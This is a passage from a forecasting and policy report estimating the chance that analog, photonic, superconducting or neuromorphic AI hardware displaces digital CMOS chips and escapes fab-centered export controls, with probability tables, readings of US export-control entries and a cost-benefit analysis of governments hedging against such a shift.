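The last column covers chips with analog neurons or synapses, and circuits that compute with electrical noise. A chip that multiplies inside a memory array counts only as analog in-memory computing.

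The reasons for the values are:

- **AI workload:** Analog memory gains most because it multiplies efficiently and also avoids fetching the weights.
- **Slower silicon:** Every family has more time to reach the market before digital chips erase its lead.
- **Scarce power:** Buyers will pay more for efficiency, but refrigeration cancels this for superconducting logic.
- **Money:** The boom helps CMOS at least as much as its challengers, and a slump would hurt challengers more.
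- **AI-assisted engineering:** Digital designers benefit at least as much as designers of new devices.
- **Changes of direction:** Photonic companies moved to optical links, leading neuromorphic designs became digital, and Rain AI gave up analog memristors.

For photonic computing, the last ratio rises from 0.5 for a 2030 deadline to 0.7 for 2035 and 1 for 2040, because sales of optical links may eventually help fund photonic processors.

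For analog in-memory computing, multiplying odds of 1 to 11 by the product of 1.6 gives odds of about 0.15 to 1, or a 13% chance of displacing digital CMOS. That chance covers several decades, which is how long most past challengers had.

### Counting one cause twice

Multiplying likelihood ratios is valid only if each one measures what its evidence adds to the evidence already counted. Considered separately, slower progress in silicon would have a ratio of 1.5 and scarce power a ratio of 1.2, but the two pieces of evidence overlap, so the table uses slightly lower values for both.

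A worse mistake would be to double the odds again on the grounds that analog in-memory computing meets some of the conditions that past winners met. The workload and silicon ratios already include those facts, so this would raise the probability from 13% to 23% without any new information.

### How long new hardware takes

*Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) lists six improvements to transistors and their manufacture, and how long each took to go from first prototype to high-volume production. Strained silicon, a stretched crystal that carries current more easily, was the fastest at about 12 years. The others took about 18, 24, 25, 34 and 40 years. A co-author who specializes in post-silicon devices picked the first six that came to mind. All six succeeded, so the list shows how long successes take but not how often attempts succeed.

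Other evidence supports the same conclusion. *The Gargini Roadmap for Semiconductors* (McLellan, 2017) reports that Paolo Gargini, the roadmap's chairman, allowed about ten years for research and five more to reach the market, and said that companies "can't buy more time". McLellan also recalls that in about 2015 industry engineers estimated that carbon nanotube and tunnel transistors would not be ready for volume production before about 2025, which proved correct. Phase-change memory took longer. It was first demonstrated in 1970, according to the memory industry conference FMS, 45 years before Intel and Micron announced 3D XPoint. A new kind of magnetic disk head took only about five years, which is rare, but it mainly replaced one thin layer of material with another.

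The current generation of analog and photonic chips had working prototypes by about 2020, so it will be about 10 years old in 2030, 15 in 2035 and 20 in 2040. Of the six improvements, none had reached volume production after 10 years, one had after 15, and two had after 20. Smoothing these counts with Laplace's rule gives a 13% chance of volume production by 2030, 25% by 2035 and 38% by 2040.

Reaching a tenth of the world's AI computation takes longer than reaching volume production, so lower figures of 15% for 2035 and 30% for 2040 seem reasonable. For analog in-memory computing, multiplying the 13% chance by 15% gives about a 2% chance of reaching that share by 2035.

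Alternative hardware has almost no chance of reaching level 3, a tenth of the world's AI computing capacity, by the end of 2030, because it would take too many chips. If the world's total grew at the 2.5-fold yearly rate that Epoch AI estimates for new capacity, it would rise from 44 million H100-equivalents in July 2026 to about 2.7 billion at the end of 2030, and a tenth of that would be 270 million. At its advertised speed, EnCharge AI's analog chip does about a tenth as much computing as an H100, so reaching level 3 would take 2.7 billion of them.

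Growth might slow. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* describes continued growth as feasible but lists shortages of chips or energy as possible obstacles. Even if growth slowed to 1.5-fold a year, analog in-memory computing would need about 270 million such chips. A forecast share of 2% for 2030 allows for the possibility of a much faster chip that nobody has announced.

### The forecast

No past challenger finished at level 2, a component in CMOS-based systems, so the forecast for that level needs a different starting point. If unfinished cases again count as half failures, the chance of reaching at least a niche is 25% and the chance of displacement is 8.3%. Level 2 lies between those two outcomes, so 15% is a reasonable starting estimate for reaching it.

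The next table gives the other inputs. A share of 30% means that, if the challenger ever succeeds, there is a 30% chance it does so before the deadline.

| Family | Combined ratio for level 2 | Share for level 2 by 2030, 2035, 2040 | Share for level 3 by 2030, 2035, 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analog in-memory | 3.9 | 30%, 60%, 75% | 2%, 15%, 30% |
| Photonic | 3 | 20%, 50%, 75% | 2%, 15%, 30% |
| Superconducting | 1.5 | 1%, 10%, 25% | near 0, 3%, 10% |
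| Neuromorphic and physics-based | 2.5 | 10%, 35%, 60% | near 0, 5%, 15% |

The level 2 shares are higher because 10,000 systems a year is a small volume for a chip company. Superconducting logic has the lowest shares because it still lacks a large, fast memory. The level 4 probability is a tenth of the level 3 probability in 2035 and a fifth in 2040, since a challenger that passes 10% needs more time to pass 50%.

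| Outcome | Analog in-memory | Photonic | Superconducting | Neuromorphic and physics-based | Any of the four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 2 or higher by 2030 | 12% | 7% | 0.2% | 3% | 17% |
| Level 2 or higher by 2035 | 24% | 17% | 2% | 11% | 36% |
| Level 2 or higher by 2040 | 31% | 26% | 5% | 18% | 48% |
| Level 3 or higher by 2030 | 0.3% | 0.1% | <0.1% | <0.1% | 0.3% |
| Level 3 or higher by 2035 | 2% | 1% | 0.3% | 0.4% | 3% |
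| Level 3 or higher by 2040 | 4% | 4% | 1% | 1% | 8% |
| Level 4 by 2030 | <0.1% | <0.1% | <0.1% | <0.1% | <0.1% |
| Level 4 by 2035 | 0.2% | 0.1% | <0.1% | <0.1% | 0.4% |
| Level 4 by 2040 | 0.8% | 0.7% | 0.2% | 0.3% | 2% |

The probabilities pass some simple checks. None falls as the deadline moves later or rises as the level gets harder. The chance that at least one of the four families reaches a given level is never below the highest chance for a single family or above the sum of all four. For levels 2 and 3, this chance is a fifth lower than it would be if the families were independent, because all of them depend on how fast silicon improves. For level 4, it equals the sum, apart from rounding, because two families can't both do most of the world's AI computation at once.

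The forecast also implies that if analog in-memory computing reaches level 2 by 2040, there is about a one-in-eight chance that it will have reached level 3 by then too. That step is hard even for start-ups whose AI chips are digital. Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026) found that research papers cite these start-ups' chips far less often than Nvidia's, and that the start-ups are settling into niches such as services that need fast responses.

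Laplace's rule applied to years gave much higher probabilities of displacement by any challenger, at 6% by 2030, 13% by 2035 and 19% by 2040. It doesn't account for the state of today's hardware. It does include challengers that nobody has proposed yet, but these would have little time to reach level 3 by 2040.

### A sceptic, an advocate and the assumption that matters most

A sceptic might give AI no special weight, start from 6.3% and set every likelihood ratio to 1. An advocate might start from 32%, which counts all six successful displacements, and keep the ratios. Both forecasts here use the same development times.

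| Forecaster | Any family at level 3 by 2030 | By 2035 | By 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptic | 0.2% | 2% | 4% |
| Central forecast | 0.3% | 3% | 8% |
| Advocate | 1% | 11% | 24% |

The advocate's starting point is too high because it adds cases chosen for their success. Even so, the advocate and the sceptic nearly agree about 2030.

Changing one assumption at a time shows which matters most to the 8% for 2040.

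| Change | Any family at level 3 by 2040 |
|---|---|
| Start from 6.3% | 6% |
| Start from 13% | 11% |
| Set every likelihood ratio to 1 | 6% |
| Double each family's combined ratio | 13% |
| Cut the time shares to a third | 3% |
| Multiply the time shares by 2.5 | 18% |

The forecast depends most on development time. The lowest figure would be right if new hardware usually took 30 years or more, and the highest would be right if it typically came to take 12 years, as strained silicon did. AI-assisted engineering could therefore affect the forecast even though its likelihood ratio is 1. It may not give challengers an advantage over digital chips, but if it shortened physical experiments as well as design, a challenger that was going to win eventually could win before 2040.

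### Published forecasts

By about September 2024, 95 people had answered Barnett's question *Will photonic tensor cores be ubiquitous in machine learning by 2030?* on the forecasting site Metaculus, and their median answer was 13%. Metaculus later showed 7%. Even 7% looks much too high for hardware that had barely reached its first customers by late 2026, although "ubiquitous" isn't the same as a 10% share.

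Market analysts expect modest sales. Yole Group's *Optical Computing 2024* (2024) predicted that optical processors would first ship in 2027 or 2028 and reach nearly a million units and over $3 billion in revenue by 2034. The start date was slightly late, because Lightelligence was already selling computing cards in 2026. A million processors would easily pass level 2, but to provide even a tenth of the AI capacity that existed in July 2026, each processor, at an average price of about $3,000, would have to match 4.4 H100s.

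The revenue would also be small compared with the market. Omdia forecast in 2025 that sales of AI chips for data centres would reach $286 billion in 2030, and Yole's $3 billion is about 1% of that. Futurum Group's *The Age of Agentic Silicon* (2026) forecasts $1.2 trillion for all data centre chips in 2030, which would make the share 0.25%.

*Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* is far more pessimistic. It gives a 20% chance that someone invents a mass-producible device better than the transistor by about 2035, a 5% chance that such a device is more than ten times better, and a 30% chance that manufacturers can then scale it up in time. Multiplying these gives a 0.3% chance that a new computing technology reaches global scale by 2043.

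The tenfold requirement accounts for almost all of the disagreement with the central forecast. Without it, the chain gives 6%, close to the 8% for 2040. The essay's argument for it is that only a very large advantage could overcome silicon's factories, software and trained workers within two decades. That is plausible for replacing silicon throughout the economy, but level 3 requires only a tenth of AI computation, and one or two large buyers could provide much of that. IBM's CMOS mainframes also beat Hitachi's mixed design by matching its speed at a lower price.

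Device experts are cautious too. In 2022, *IEEE Spectrum* asked seven of them what transistors would be like in 2047 (StatNano, 2022). One, Sayeef Salahuddin of the University of California, Berkeley, said that transistors "will remain the most important computing element" (CITRIS's *King Liu, Salahuddin talk future of transistors with IEEE Spectrum*). His prediction counts against photonic and superconducting computing but not against analog chips built from ordinary transistors.

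GESDA, a Geneva foundation, makes the most optimistic forecast. In *Optical Computing*, it expects photonic hardware to become mainstream for AI within five years and to replace conventional hardware in several important tasks within 25. The five-year forecast conflicts with Lightmatter's plans, which put photonic computing in 2030 or later. Katti and colleagues expect hybrids of analog and digital computing to have a large economic impact over the next 10 to 20 years. Such hybrids could have that impact at level 2 without ever reaching level 3.

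### Events that should change the estimate

The table shows how much various events should change a family's chance of reaching level 3 by 2040, starting from 4%, the current forecast for both analog in-memory and photonic computing.

| Event | Likelihood ratio | New probability |
|---|---|---|
| A large cloud company serves a leading model to paying users, with the new hardware doing most of the multiplication | 8 | 25% |
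| One of the five largest cloud companies places a firm order worth at least $1 billion | 5 | 17% |
| An independent laboratory finds that a whole system uses a third of the energy of current digital chips, on the same model at the same accuracy | 4 | 14% |
| Digital AI chips improve by less than 15% a year in energy efficiency for three years | 1.5 | 6% |
| A second-generation product reaches customers within six months of its announced date | 2 | 8% |
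| A leading developer gives up computing for optical links or digital chips | 0.7 | 3% |
| A simulation predicts a thousandfold gain | 1.05 | 4% |

Orders from the largest cloud companies should get a high ratio because, by Epoch AI's estimate, five of them owned 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025. An energy measurement has to cover the whole system, including memory, converters and cooling.

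Simulations should hardly change the estimate, because they show large speedups for technologies that fail as well as for those that succeed. *Bio-inspired Learning and Decision-Making with Probabilistic In-Memory Computing Hardware* (2026) reports that a model of an analog in-memory processor, which nobody has built, ran one AI method over a thousand times as fast as data centre GPUs and TPUs. The method makes use of the hardware's noise to generate random samples.

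The ratios for these events also overlap. A cloud company would probably measure energy use before placing a billion-dollar order, so a forecaster who had already raised the estimate because of the order should raise it only slightly when the measurement came out.

A forecaster also has to lower the estimate when a hoped-for event does not happen. Suppose the independent energy measurement has a 10% chance of appearing by the end of 2028 and would raise the estimate from 4% to 14%. If it does not appear by then, the estimate should fall to about 2.9%, because the two possible estimates, weighted by their chances, must average 4%.

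### Scoring the forecast later

A forecaster should save a dated copy of the probabilities and the rules for deciding each outcome, and score later revisions separately. The forecaster should be able to decide the outcomes for the three deadlines early in 2031, 2036 and 2041, using company reports for level 2.

The level 3 results will probably be little help in choosing between the three forecasts. If no family reaches level 3 by 2035, all three will have good Brier scores on the "any" question: 0.0004 for the sceptic, 0.0009 for the central forecast and 0.012 for the advocate.

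Level 2 is a better test because success is more likely. Suppose analog in-memory computing reaches it by 2030 and the other three families do not. The central forecast's average Brier score for the four would be 0.20, compared with 0.25 for a forecast of zero for every family. If none of them reached level 2, the scores would be 0.005 and 0. The central forecast would therefore score 0.05 better than the zero forecast if only analog in-memory computing succeeds, and 0.005 worse if every family fails.

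## What fab-centered controls depend on and which new hardware they would catch

Whether a successful challenger would weaken fab-centered controls depends on which suppliers its complete system needs and on whether export rules written for digital processors cover hardware that computes in other ways.

### Where supply is concentrated

The Dutch government has never let ASML, the only maker of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, ship one to China. ASML and Nikon make the next-best kind, immersion machines, which put water between the lens and the wafer. A factory can use them to make 7-nanometre-class chips by exposing each layer of the chip several times, as China's largest chipmaker, SMIC, does. US federal regulations are detailed enough to include an entry for technology that raises the output of certain lithography machines by more than 1%.

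Only TSMC, Samsung and Intel make logic chips in volume with EUV machines. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make almost all high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor. American controls limit such memory to 2 gigabytes a second per square millimetre. An HBM3 stack delivers about 819 gigabytes a second from roughly 110 square millimetres, or about 7.4 per square millimetre. The last step, advanced packaging, joins processor and memory on a shared base with thousands of fine connections. TSMC does most of it for AI chips.

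### What each family would still need

The part of a challenger that does arithmetic in a new way rarely needs extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography. According to *Controlling Light*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, Lightmatter reportedly used a 90-nanometre process for its optical circuits. But it paired them with 12-nanometre electronics, which do everything except the multiplication.

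Suppose that multiplication takes 30% of a system's energy and a challenger eliminates that use. If the rest of the work runs on digital chips one generation older, which need about 1.4 times as much energy for it, the system still uses 0.7 × 1.4, or 98%, of the original energy, and almost the whole saving is lost. This is a worst case, since some of the remaining 70% goes to memory and cooling, but it shows why a challenger that wins a large market would probably want leading-edge digital chips around its core.

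The last column of the table gives a judgement of the chance that a hardware family would not need a leading-edge fab if it supplied a tenth of the world's AI computation (level 3).

| Family | Core | Digital chips | Memory | Packaging | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analog in-memory | 14 nanometres or older | For attention and control | Less HBM, because weights stay in the array | To join many arrays | 40% |
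| Photonic | About 90 nanometres | For everything except multiplication | HBM in most designs | To join optical and electronic chips | 30% |
| Superconducting | Older lithography | For control and links to other computers | Large conventional memory | For links between cold and warm parts | 60% |
| Neuromorphic and physics-based | Often older CMOS | Varies by design | HBM for large models | Varies by design | 50% |

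Photonic computing gets the lowest figure because most designs fetch their weights from ordinary memory and need fast electronics at every input and output. Superconducting logic gets the highest because its circuits are digital and could take over more of the work. The average of the four figures, weighted by each family's chance of reaching level 3 by 2040, is about 40%.

The converters in analog and photonic systems gain less from smaller transistors than logic does, so older factories can make good ones. However, American companies such as Analog Devices and Texas Instruments lead the market for the fastest converters, so export controls can also work by restricting sales of those parts.

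### The thresholds for AI chips

The main American rule for AI chips is entry 3A090 of the Commerce Control List. It covers "Integrated circuits having one or more digital processing units" with either a *total processing performance* (TPP) of 4,800 or more, or a TPP of 1,600 or more and a *performance density* of 5.92 or more. Paragraph 3A090.b covers somewhat weaker chips. The entry exempts chips with a TPP below 4,800 that are not designed or marketed for data centres.

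TPP equals 2 × MacTOPS × bit length, totaled over all the processing units on the chip. MacTOPS is the peak number of multiply-and-add steps, in trillions per second, and bit length is the length of the longer of the two numbers being multiplied. Since data sheets usually count a multiplication and an addition as two operations, TPP is the advertised speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length. The table applies the formula to hardware from earlier sections, using 16 bits for Lightmatter and assuming 8 for the rest.

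| Hardware | Trillions of operations per second | TPP |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | About 2,000 | About 16,000 |
| EnCharge EN100 | 200 | 1,600 |
| Lightmatter's processor | 65.5 | 1,048 |
| Lightelligence's PACE | 8 | About 65 |
| McMahon's proposed free-space machine | 200,000 | 1.6 million |

None of the existing challengers reaches the main threshold of 4,800. EnCharge's chip would just reach 1,600, but the company aims it at laptops and other small devices, so the exemption would apply. The proposed optical machine would reach more than 300 times the main threshold, if the entry covers it.

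Whether the export control entry covers an analog chip depends on how a regulator reads the words "digital processing units". Almost every analog chip contains some digital circuits. If the regulator counts only the work those circuits do, a chip with a small digital controller and a huge analog array would have a low total processing performance (TPP). On a broader reading, one digital unit brings the chip under the entry, and the analog array then counts toward TPP too, because the formula covers "all processing units". A note to the entry supports the broader reading by naming in-memory processors and neural processors as examples, but it does not settle the question because many in-memory processors are entirely digital.

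Bit length causes another problem, because an analog array has no fixed number of bits. Suppose a chip performs 375 trillion multiply-and-add steps a second, takes its inputs from 8-bit converters, and is accurate only to 4 bits. Counting 8 bits gives a TPP of 6,000, which is over the limit, and counting 4 gives 3,000. For analog-to-digital converters, the same regulations define resolution as the number of output bits, regardless of accuracy. Entry 3A090 has no such rule for analog multiplication, although its definition of bit length refers to the inputs, which favours the higher figure. Hardware that doesn't multiply and add, such as Extropic's circuits for generating random bits, has no meaningful TPP.

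Performance density is TPP divided by chip area, counting only logic chips with non-planar transistors, the raised or wrapped kind that manufacturers adopted at about 16 nanometres. A processor made entirely on an older process has a counted area of zero, so its performance density is undefined. In a system that mixes older and newer processes, excluding the older chips' area raises the density. A photonic accelerator with a TPP of 2,000 and a 100-square-millimetre control chip at 12 nanometres would have a density of 20, well over the 5.92 limit, however large its optical chip was.

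Chip factories and packaging companies have to apply a rougher test. They must presume that a logic chip made at 16 nanometres or below belongs under 3A090 and is meant for a data centre, unless one of several exceptions applies. One exception depends on the number of transistors in the finished package, with a basic limit of 30 billion. Transistor count is a reasonable proxy for the power of a digital processor, but a photonic accelerator could do most of its arithmetic with light and have a control chip with far fewer than 30 billion transistors. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that the government narrowed these exceptions in November 2026 for chip designers in some countries, and lists no change to the performance thresholds.

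### Older entries that name new kinds of computer

Export-control entry 4A004 covers "systolic array", "neural" and "optical" computers by type, with no minimum speed. It is on a list shared by about forty countries under the Wassenaar Arrangement, an agreement on military and dual-use exports. In principle, a slow laboratory machine of one of these types could need a licence for export to China when a much faster digital computer did not.

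The definitions cover less hardware than their names suggest. For example, a systolic array computer is defined as one whose user can control the flow of data at the level of individual logic gates. Google's TPU has a systolic array, but its users cannot do that, so it falls outside the definition.

An optical computer must represent data with light and have logic elements "based on directly coupled optical devices". This description fits the all-optical processor Akhetonics wants to build. Lightelligence's and Lightmatter's processors are harder to classify, because light passes directly from one optical element to the next within a multiplication, but electronics handle the results. Microsoft's optical computer also sends its signals through analog electronics each time they go around the loop.

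Under the same entry, a neural computer is hardware that can change the weights and number of its connections in response to earlier data. That could cover Intel's Loihi 2, which can learn as it runs but is a digital chip and so not a challenger to digital CMOS. It might not cover an analog memory chip, which is a challenger, if the owner loads the weights once and does not change them.

Entry 4A090 covers computers that contain chips above the 3A090 limits, and a note to the entry includes analog and hybrid computers. But an analog computer is covered only if one of its chips exceeds those limits, and it is unclear how to apply the limits' digital units and bit length to an analog chip.

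The controls cover superconducting logic most clearly. Entry 3A001.d.1 applies to digital circuits with superconducting gates if each gate's delay multiplied by its power is below 10⁻¹⁴ joules. Modern superconducting circuits use around 10⁻¹⁹ joules per switching event, about a hundred-thousandth of that limit, so the entry would cover practically any useful superconducting processor. The 3A090 thresholds could also apply, because such a processor is digital.

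Entry 3A001 also controls some supporting parts. It covers 8-bit and 9-bit analog-to-digital converter chips if they take more than 1.3 billion samples a second. PACE runs at up to 1 billion cycles a second, so converters that matched its speed would fall below this limit. The limit applies to each channel separately unless several take turns sampling one signal, so an analog array with 512 slow converters does not count as one fast converter. Another paragraph covers optical circuits for signal processing, but only if they contain a laser, a detector and waveguides. Many designs keep the laser on a separate chip, which could exclude them.

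These entries restrict exports, so they have little effect on a photonic computer that a Chinese company designs, makes with Chinese tools and sells in China. The controls would affect such a product only if the factory still needed foreign machines, materials or components.

### Licences for China in 2026

American policy towards China changed twice in 2026. Until January, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency in charge of export controls, generally refused licences for advanced AI chips. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) introduced case-by-case review for chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X fall below both limits. An exporter must show that American customers have enough supply, and an independent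 American laboratory must test the chips. Shipments of a product to China and Macau can't exceed half of those to American users.

The bandwidth limit would hardly affect analog in-memory chips, which rarely fetch weights from outside, so only the TPP limit would constrain them.

BIS approved licences to sell more than 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to China between December 2025 and May 2026, out of 3.4 million that companies had applied for, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026). The records, which a congressional committee released, mark the chips as approved but not shipped. Three people told The Information that the head of BIS had pressed staff to speed up H200 approvals. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026) reports that Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China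 in the third quarter and then stopped shipping them.

The November rule, Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), also requires a licence to send advanced chips to data centres anywhere that will provide large amounts of computing power to companies headquartered in China or other countries under US arms embargoes. The threshold is a combined TPP of 12 million, equal to about 750 H100s. Most sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where officials see a higher risk of diversion, need a licence too. The data-centre rule covers chips and computers that meet the 3A090 limits, so it would not apply to photonic computers that fell only under the older entry for optical computers.

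### China's photonic and other non-CMOS chips

Some Chinese officials and executives have described photonic chips as a way around American controls. According to CSIS, the economist Chen Wenling argued in March 2023 that the chips could let China "change lanes and overtake". The president of Sintone, a Beijing company planning a photonic production line, reportedly said China could make them domestically because they need no EUV machines. China's five-year plan for 2021–25 also called for national laboratories in photonics, along with many other fields.

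The manufacturing claim is largely correct. Light in a silicon chip travels along channels hundreds of nanometres wide, and SMEE, China's main maker of lithography machines, advertises a machine that can print 90-nanometre features. Researchers at Tsinghua University reportedly had SMIC make ACCEL, a chip that combines optical and analog electronic computing, on a 180-nanometre process. They reported that on certain vision tasks the chip was 3,000 times as fast as a leading GPU and 4 million times as energy-efficient.

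ACCEL is much weaker evidence that photonic chips can replace the processors China cannot buy, because vision tasks suit optics unusually well, while large language models need far more memory and many other operations. Lightelligence's chief executive claimed in 2020 that photonics would let 28-nanometre electronics match 7-nanometre ones. By the TPP measure, the company's PACE has about 1/240 of an H100's performance. Its later accelerator, Hummingbird, had 28-nanometre electronics and used light to carry data between electronic chips, so it is evidence for optical interconnect rather than photonic computing. CSIS judges that photonic chips are unlikely to replace electronic ones soon.

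Chinese laboratories are working on other challengers. In 2024 a group at Peking University built a small AI processor from about 3,000 carbon nanotube transistors, and in 2025 a group at Fudan University built a simple processor from 5,900 molybdenum disulphide transistors. Also in 2025, another Peking University group used analog memory chips from a commercial factory to solve 16-by-16 matrix problems with 24-bit precision, which is impressive for analog hardware, though the matrices were small. None of these chips needed EUV, but they are all far from replacing a GPU.

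Export controls give China more reason to keep developing photonic chips. A Chinese company that cannot buy the best digital chips may accept a photonic one that an American buyer would reject. But Chinese buyers have spent far more on digital processors from Huawei and others than on photonic ones.

### The chance of an escape

Hardware would escape fab-centered controls if it displaced digital CMOS, did not need leading-edge fabs, and reached large volumes before governments could adapt their rules. The probability of escape is the product of the probabilities of these three conditions, each estimated assuming the earlier ones hold. In the earlier hypothetical case, the first two probabilities were 5% and 40%, giving a 2% chance that both conditions hold. If the third has a 30% chance, the probability of escape is 0.6%.

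The 40% matches the average across the four families. It may be slightly high because a system that needs no leading-edge fab could still need HBM or advanced packaging.

As for the 30%, the record shows that regulators can act quickly once they have decided what to do, but deciding takes longer. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) filed the November 2026 rule on a Monday, and it took effect that Thursday. BIS issued its first broad controls on AI chips in October 2022 and revised them a year later in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), but renting controlled chips over the internet remained largely outside the rules for another three years. BIS had held since 2009 that providing computing power remotely was not an export, as *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) explains.

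A challenger would probably need several years to grow from its first large order to a tenth of the world's AI computation, and large orders are hard to hide. Regulators would have time to rewrite a control entry that mentions only digital units, but this would achieve little if every important supplier was already in China. The 30% chance that the rules fail to keep up includes both the risk that regulators act too slowly and the risk that they lack leverage.

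The next table replaces the 5% with the forecasts for any family reaching level 3.

| Deadline | Sceptic | Central forecast | Advocate |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2030 | 0.02% | 0.04% | 0.1% |
| End of 2035 | 0.2% | 0.4% | 1.3% |
| End of 2040 | 0.5% | 1.0% | 2.9% |

The last two factors are rougher estimates than the first. If they were 60% and 50%, the central figure for 2040 would rise from 1.0% to 2.4%.

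A more serious objection is that level 3 may be the wrong threshold for this purpose. A challenger with 2% of the world's AI computation would be far from displacing digital CMOS, but if all of it were in China, it would matter for export controls. The forecasts do not cover that outcome directly. If a forecaster gave it a 15% chance by 2040, between the figures for levels 2 and 3, and left the other two factors unchanged, the chance of this smaller escape would be 1.8%. The 40% factor might also be too low here, since a Chinese manufacturer without access to EUV would design for older factories from the start.

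### Nearer pressures on the controls

Other pressures already involve hundreds of thousands of chips. The table compares them with the world's installed capacity in July 2026, about 44 million H100-equivalents. Where only a dollar value is known, it is converted to a chip count at $30,000 a chip.

| Pressure | Scale | Share of world capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Licences for China, December 2025 to May 2026 | 879,000 chips approved | About 2% |
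| Nvidia's licensed sales to China in one quarter | $2.4 billion, or about 80,000 chips | 0.2% |
| Megaspeed's purchases, some possibly diverted | $12 billion, or up to 400,000 chips | Up to 0.9% |
| Huawei's planned output of its 910C chip in 2026 | About 600,000 chips | About 1% |

Licensing is potentially the largest of these, and it needs no new technology. Approving all 3.4 million chips in the applications would have allowed China to import about 8% of the world's capacity. Policy can also tighten just as much, as the November rule shows.

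The scale of smuggling is much less certain. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, mentions reports of $12 billion in deals between Nvidia and Megaspeed, and says some of the chips may have gone to China. The Center for a New American Security, another Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000.

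China's own digital chips put more lasting pressure on the controls. Huawei's 910C does roughly 80% as much arithmetic as an H100, and SMIC can make such chips with immersion machines. Output depends on how many working chips each wafer yields and on the supply of HBM, so the controls still have some effect. But SMIC is improving a technology that already runs large AI models, while the makers of photonic and analog chips have yet to show that theirs can. Lightelligence's revenue from optical computing was about $2.8 million in the first half of 2026, enough to buy roughly 90 GPUs.

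If new hardware has a 1% chance of escaping the controls by 2040, and would then supply a tenth of the world's AI computation, the expected loss is about 0.1%, much less than the 2% covered by six months of licences. This comparison leaves out how long each loss would last. Smuggled and licensed Nvidia chips come from TSMC, so governments can cut off later supplies and wait for the old chips to become obsolete. They could not do this to a successful challenger whose whole supply chain was outside their control.

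## Hedging compute governance against an unlikely hardware shift

Whether a government should prepare for a 1% chance that new hardware escapes fab-centered controls by 2040 depends on what the preparations would cost and how much damage they would prevent.

### The hedging rule

Weather forecasters have a standard model for this kind of decision, the *cost-loss model*. *GenCast* (2023), a paper on AI weather forecasting, credits it to Thompson (1952) and Murphy (1977). A user who can pay a cost *C* to avoid a loss *L* should do so when the probability of the harmful event is greater than *C*/*L*. For example, a farmer who can protect a $20,000 crop from frost for $1,000 should pay when the chance of frost is above 5%. A user without a forecast can compare *C*/*L* with the event's base rate, as *Statistical post-processing of heat index ensemble forecasts* (2020) explains.

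Few hedges against a hardware shift would prevent all the loss it caused. A partial hedge is still worthwhile if it costs less than the probability of the shift multiplied by the loss the hedge would prevent.

The loss is the hardest number to estimate, because there is no agreed dollar value for losing control over the supply of AI chips. The examples here use $100 billion as a placeholder. The cheaper hedge is a team of specialists who monitor new hardware and review the control lists, which costs $5 million a year from 2027 to 2040. The more expensive one is a $2 billion fund for domestic companies that develop challengers to digital CMOS. The share of the loss that each hedge would prevent is also an assumption.

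| Hedge | Cost | Share of loss prevented | Expected benefit at 1% | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review team | $70 million | 25% | $250 million | 0.28% |
| Research fund | $2 billion | 50% | $500 million | 4% |

The team is worth its cost even at the sceptic's 0.5% chance of escape, but the fund is not, even at the advocate's 2.9%. Both results depend on the size of the loss. At a 1% chance of escape, the fund would be worth its cost if the loss were more than $400 billion.

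### What waiting is worth

A government can also postpone the expensive hedge until it knows more. Suppose there is a 2% chance that, by the end of 2030, a large Chinese cloud company serves a leading model on photonic hardware made entirely in Chinese factories. By the earlier estimates, photonic computing would have a 25% chance of reaching level 3 by 2040 after such an event. The hardware would clearly not need a leading-edge fab, and foreign governments might have a 60% chance of failing to contain it, so the chance of escape would be about 15%. Without such an event, the chance of escape would fall from 1% to 0.7%.

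If the government started the fund only after the event, the fund might prevent 40% of the loss instead of 50%. With a 15% chance of escape, that would be worth $6 billion, or $4 billion more than the fund's $2 billion cost. Waiting therefore has an expected gain of 2% of $4 billion, or $80 million, while starting now has an expected loss of $1.5 billion.

Waiting can be better even when the hedge passes the rule. If the loss were $500 billion, starting the fund now would gain $0.5 billion on average, while waiting would gain $0.56 billion because the government would probably never have to spend the money. But if a late start prevented only 20% of the loss, waiting would gain only $0.26 billion, and starting now would be better.

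### Monitoring and periodic review

Waiting works only if somebody notices the event in time. In *An Assessment of the U.S. and Chinese Industrial Bases in Quantum Technology*, a RAND Corporation study for the US Defense Department, Parker, Gonzales and colleagues (2022) designed a system for monitoring another young technology. They developed 31 measures of a country's quantum industry and profiled more than 150 firms. They recommended tracking the finances and ownership of start-ups and the movement of components, products and skilled workers between countries. They also wanted manufacturers to report overseas sales privately to the government. A team monitoring alternative AI hardware would also track prototypes, pilot production lines and orders from cloud companies.

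Public information may not be enough. Parker and colleagues found estimates of the Chinese government's spending on quantum research ranging from $84 million to almost $3 billion a year, so they could not tell whether it outspent the American government. Private sales reports would improve a government's knowledge of its own companies but not of a rival's. The reports would also put trade secrets in one place, where a leak could do more harm.

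The periodic reviews that Sastry and colleagues recommend would take place at least once a year and look for rules that have become too strict or too loose. US law already requires a review of controlled pathogens and toxins at least every two years. Asia Society's *Rethinking the Small Yard High Fence* suggests a standing technical advisory process to support regular updates. A review is of little use if the reviewers can't assess the hardware. In a letter to the Commerce Department, the House China Select Committee (2024) asked what knowledge and talent the department would need to assess silicon photonics.

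### Thresholds for delivered performance

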